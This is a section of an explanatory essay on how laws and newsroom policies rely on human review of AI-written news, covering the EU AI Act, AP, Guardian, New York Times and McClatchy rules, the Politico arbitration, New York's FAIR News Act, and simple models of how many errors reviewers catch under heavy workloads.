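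Telling the models to treat assurances as claims that needed checking seemed to work at first, but the improvement did not hold up on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which notes were false, worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant. The equivalent for an article would be to compare each quotation with the transcript in a separate request, which takes more computing time but doesn't depend on the first tool's assurance.

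## Laws and newsroom rules that rely on human review

Most laws and newsroom policies on machine-written text either require a person to review it or excuse the publisher from another duty if a person has. They seldom specify how the reviewer should check the text or how many errors the review should catch.

### Article 14: knowing about automation bias

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

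Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's students knew that their computer aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects other causes of the bias, including the setting in which people use a system. A supplier can add a warning to the screen, but the employer decides how many cases each person must review. Another article of the Act requires employers to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, but these people can still have too little time.

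Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border work. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they worked together. If two people check separately and each catches 60% of false matches, they should catch 84% between them (1 − 0.4²), as long as they don't tend to miss the same ones.

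The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In any case, Article 14 doesn't normally cover a tool that writes news.

### Article 50(4): review instead of a label

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A publisher can leave out the label if the text has been through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

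The law therefore doesn't require anyone to review AI-written news. A newspaper can publish an unread AI summary of a town council's decision as long as it labels the summary. But labels can reduce readers' trust in a publisher, and careful review costs money. If a quick glance were enough to remove the need for a label, a publisher could avoid both problems.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge, which must include fact-checking. A spelling check, a review by another AI system or "cursory editorial approval" does not qualify. If an AI system makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exemption for human-reviewed text no longer applies.

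Under this reading, it wouldn't be enough for Bloomberg's journalists to control whether a summary appears. Somebody would also have to read the summary and check its facts. VG's second AI model wouldn't be enough either, but the journalists' review of what that model lets through could be enough.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. It may be hard to prove that a check was cursory, because even an editor who spent 20 seconds on a news story can say that they reviewed it. The guidelines let news organisations rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards to show that they comply.

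The first draft of a voluntary code of practice asked for more evidence, including documentation of human review. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that this would be difficult in practice and could conflict with constitutional freedoms. They have a point, since a hostile government could use records of how editors handled a story. But without any records, outsiders can't tell whether an editor reviewed the text carefully or just signed off on it.

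The exemption depends on whether a suitable person examined the text, and it doesn't require them to catch a minimum share of errors. The reporters who checked the *Sacramento Bee* article about Eric Swalwell missed the mistake, but they knew the subject well, so their review might still have met the Commission's definition.

### What news organisations promise

In its first standards on generative AI, issued in 2023, the Associated Press told staff to treat the output as "unvetted source material", so a journalist should verify an AI's claim as they would one from an unfamiliar source (AP). The agency later allowed AI to suggest headlines, which an editor must review (America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*). It revised its rules again in July 2026. Journalists may now use AI for tasks such as translation and story summaries, but a journalist must review all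 the output (MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines*, 2026).

*The Guardian* puts more emphasis on permission. In March 2026, it amended its editorial code to require human oversight and a senior editor's approval for significant uses of AI, according to Creative Brands' *The Guardian Updates Editorial Code to Define Clear Rules for Generative AI*. This approval could stop an unsuitable project, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked a particular sentence against its source.

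*The New York Times* bars freelancers from submitting anything that generative AI has produced or altered, while staff have their own guidelines and approved tools (Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents*). The freelancer rule wouldn't have prevented the false Poilievre quotation, because a staff member wrote the article it appeared in.

Some policies make exceptions where people can't review everything in advance. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows a chatbot to answer readers without prior human review if it has safeguards and verified training material, and editors monitor it regularly. This is more honest than promising to review answers that appear within seconds, but how well it works depends on how many answers the editors read.

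Under McClatchy's public policy, *To our readers*, editors review AI summaries before publication. For template-written stories, editors approve the data sources and test the templates, and the software then publishes them by itself. The policy tells readers who have heard of AI "hallucinations" that the company's automated content "does not use that type of technology". That may be true of the templates, but McClatchy's content scaling agent runs on a language model. TheWrap reported in April 2026 that the company had taken its public AI guidelines offline.

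| Organisation | Who reviews or approves | What they check against | Record of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | A journalist | AP's sourcing standards | None mentioned |
| *The Guardian* | Journalists, with senior approval for significant uses | Not specified | None mentioned |
| *The New York Times* | The reporter, according to its correction | Not specified | None mentioned |
| McClatchy | An editor or the original reporters | The original story and reporting materials | No review log mentioned, but a promise to disclose corrections |

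The policies are clearer about who is responsible than about what that person has to do. "Human oversight" could mean anything from checking every quotation to having a senior editor on call. The AP's instruction to treat AI output like unvetted source material is the most useful, because it requires journalists to look for confirmation outside the AI's text.

A publisher can also change its own rules. The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back* quotes a union officer who complained that McClatchy wanted to keep the right to change its internal policies at any time. It also reports that editors usually review the company's AI-made lists of stories, but the reporters who wrote those stories seldom see the lists beforehand. As a result, the people most likely to notice outdated information usually can't correct it before publication.

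### A union contract and a New York bill

Newsroom rules are harder to change when they are part of a union contract. In 2024 the PEN Guild, which represents journalists at the American news company Politico and its sister publication E&E News, agreed a contract that included rules on AI. Politico had to give 60 days' notice of AI tools that would materially affect its journalists' jobs, and negotiate over them. AI used in newsgathering had to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

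The union challenged two products, one that posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage and another that wrote reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers. An arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract in both cases, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Nobody had edited the live summaries before publication, and Politico had left their factual errors uncorrected. The subscriber reports also had no editorial review and contained "glaring errors".

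Politico later agreed to close both tools, according to *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This account of the dispute comes mostly from the winning side, but the ruling shows that a promise of human oversight can have consequences if somebody outside management can enforce it. The ruling provides little evidence about automation bias among editors, because Politico hadn't asked any to review the text. The arbitrator also didn't have to decide how thorough a review had to be.

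The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would originally have required a human worker to review any news content that generative AI had created "in whole or in material part", with the authority to approve, reject or change it. Unlike in the EU, review would not in itself have removed the duty to label the text.

New York legislators dropped the human review requirement from the FAIR News Act before passing it in June 2026. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) explains that the final version requires only labels on content that AI "substantially" created. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) reports fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones. As of 1 October, Governor Kathy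 Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed the bill, and she had until 31 December to decide.

The remaining exemption could reward rewriting instead of fact-checking. Publishers don't need a label if the content is eligible for copyright, which depends on how much a human contributed to it. Rewriting an AI draft might therefore remove the need for a label even if the editor checked no facts, while verifying every fact without changing the text might not.

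Critics of the bill, including the R Street Institute and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, argue that the state should not interfere with editorial decisions. Hochul raised a similar concern in November when she vetoed a different bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers (Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, supports the FAIR bill because newsrooms can otherwise ignore or change their own policies. A union contract avoids much of the free-speech problem because the government doesn't write it, but it protects only newsrooms that have one.

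### Can reviewers do what the rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Many relied on officials to notice when an algorithm was wrong and overrule it, but Green found that research gave little reason to think people could do this reliably.

Green argued that policies requiring human review can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. A government may adopt a flawed algorithm more readily because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person, who may have had little control over their decisions. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

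Both problems can arise in a newsroom. McClatchy cited its reporters' review as evidence that the Swalwell article was factual, and the *Times* blamed its false quotation on the reporter who hadn't checked it. The *Times* reporter may well have deserved the blame, but when a company requires its reporters to check AI versions of their stories on top of their usual work, blaming them for an error hides the company's part in it.

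Green's argument applies less strongly to some editing than to many government decisions. An editor can check a quotation against a recording, but an official can't look up whether someone will commit a predicted crime. Even so, professional translators in one experiment missed more than half of the planted errors with the source text beside them.

Supporters of human review can reply that a named person has a reason to check. In the earlier example, an editor who stood to lose $10 from an error had reason to check a claim only if its chance of being wrong was above 25%. If being publicly responsible raises that loss to $50, the threshold for the same $2 check falls to 2 / (0.8 × 50), or 5%.

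However, if a heavy workload raises the cost of the same check to $10, the threshold returns to 25%. Responsibility works best when it falls on someone who can change the workload. The EU's approach fits this fairly well, because it normally holds the publishing company responsible for labelling rather than the individual journalist.

When someone is responsible for an article, people it misquotes also have someone to complain to. Under the Commission's guidelines, publishers should make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. Complaints can help even if the review itself catches very little, but only if the publisher acts on them, which the American newspapers in Maier's study seldom did.

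The reply therefore justifies naming someone responsible, but it doesn't answer Green's demand for evidence that the review works.

### Making review testable

A review stops an error only if the reviewer examines the text, notices the error and gets it fixed:

share of errors stopped = share examined × share noticed × share fixed

If reviewers examine texts containing 90% of the errors, notice 60% of the errors in those texts, and get 90% of the errors they notice fixed, they stop about 49% of all errors. A rule that a person must review every text addresses only the first step, and a busy reviewer may not follow even that rule.

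To notice an invented quotation, reviewers need enough time to examine each text and access to its sources. They should also be independent of whoever produced the draft. Benj Edwards and Peter Vandermeersch both gathered quotations with AI and were then responsible for checking their own notes. Reviewers also need the power to stop publication until an error is fixed, even when a manager wants the article out quickly.

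A log can record who reviewed a text, for how long, which sources they opened and what they changed. But a reviewer can fill in a log without reading carefully, so a newsroom also needs to plant errors in some texts and measure how many reviewers catch. Published corrections can also reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

A publisher could use these measurements to set a target. If 2% of a tool's drafts contain an error and the publisher will accept errors in no more than 0.5% of its published texts, reviewers must catch at least 75% of those drafts. If they catch only 49% in tests, the review isn't good enough, and the publisher can give reviewers more time or stop using the tool.

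Publishers could release only the overall results from their logs, or let an outside auditor or a union inspect the records, without giving the logs to the government. Either option would meet much of the Scandinavian unions' objection while still giving readers some evidence.

McClatchy's rules for its content scaling agent meet some of these conditions better than others:

| Condition | McClatchy's rules and practice |
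|---|---|
| Known detection rate | The company says it tracks its tools' accuracy, but its policy gives no figures |
| Time and sources | Reporters have their original material, but several complained about the extra work |
| Power to reject | The policy gives editors "complete control", but managers pressed staff to use the tool |
| Independence from the drafter | The original reporters check a version that the tool wrote |
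| Log of reviews | The policy doesn't mention one |
| Published corrections | The policy promises them, but the *Bee* removed the disputed sentence without one |

The original reporters are well placed to check the text because they know what their sources said, but it is less clear that they can reject it. TheWrap reports that Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, told staff in March 2026 that journalists who are "defiant will fall behind". A reporter who hears this may hesitate to delay an AI version over a sentence that is merely unclear.

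Small errors have also slipped through in the *Bee*'s AI-assisted evening roundups, which CJR reports mixed up the days of the week. The company could plant similar mistakes in drafts to test whether reviewers catch them. At present it can show that somebody reviewed an article, but readers cannot judge from its published policy how well it was reviewed.

### More text for the same reviewers

Even a good review process can fail if the amount of text grows faster than the time available to check it. Nelson told the same meeting that "we need more stories and we need more inventory." The content scaling agent can adapt a story for up to five audiences at a time, in versions of 200 to 1,500 words.

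Checking an AI summary can take longer than reading it, because the reviewer may also have to read the original. The *Miami Herald* published a 212-word AI summary of a story of nearly 1,100 words about weighing scales in supermarkets. At 240 words a minute, reading both takes about five and a half minutes, not counting the time needed to compare facts. The original reporter could probably work faster, but an editor new to the story would get through only about 11 such summaries an hour.

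Suppose an editor has five hours a day for reviewing, needs ten minutes to check a text carefully, and catches 80% of the errors in the texts they check. The editor can check 30 texts a day, so if there are 20 to publish, they check them all. If a tool turns the 20 stories into 100 texts, 70 go out unchecked, and the share of all errors caught falls to 24% (0.3 × 0.8).

If 2% of the texts contain an error, the newsroom used to publish 0.08 faulty texts a day, or about one every 12 days (20 × 0.02 × 0.2). It now publishes about 1.5 a day (100 × 0.02 × 0.76). Its output has grown fivefold, but the number of faulty texts it publishes has grown nineteenfold, even though neither the tool nor the editor has become less accurate. The editor could instead spend three minutes on every text, but would then have less time to open the sources.

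People also reviewed a smaller share of the changes at the software company that doubled its developers' output. In journalism, TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* mentions a *Fortune* editor who produced more than 600 articles with AI in eight months. That is about three and a half per working day, or a little over two hours each. Two hours may be plenty to check a short article, but that time also has to cover the reporting and writing.

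The newsroom in the example would need nearly 17 hours of reviewing a day to check all 100 texts properly, more than three times what it has. If it can't pay for that, it could limit its output to 30 texts. It could also publish the other 70 unreviewed with labels, as EU law allows, but the labels would not remove the errors, and few readers are likely to check the facts.
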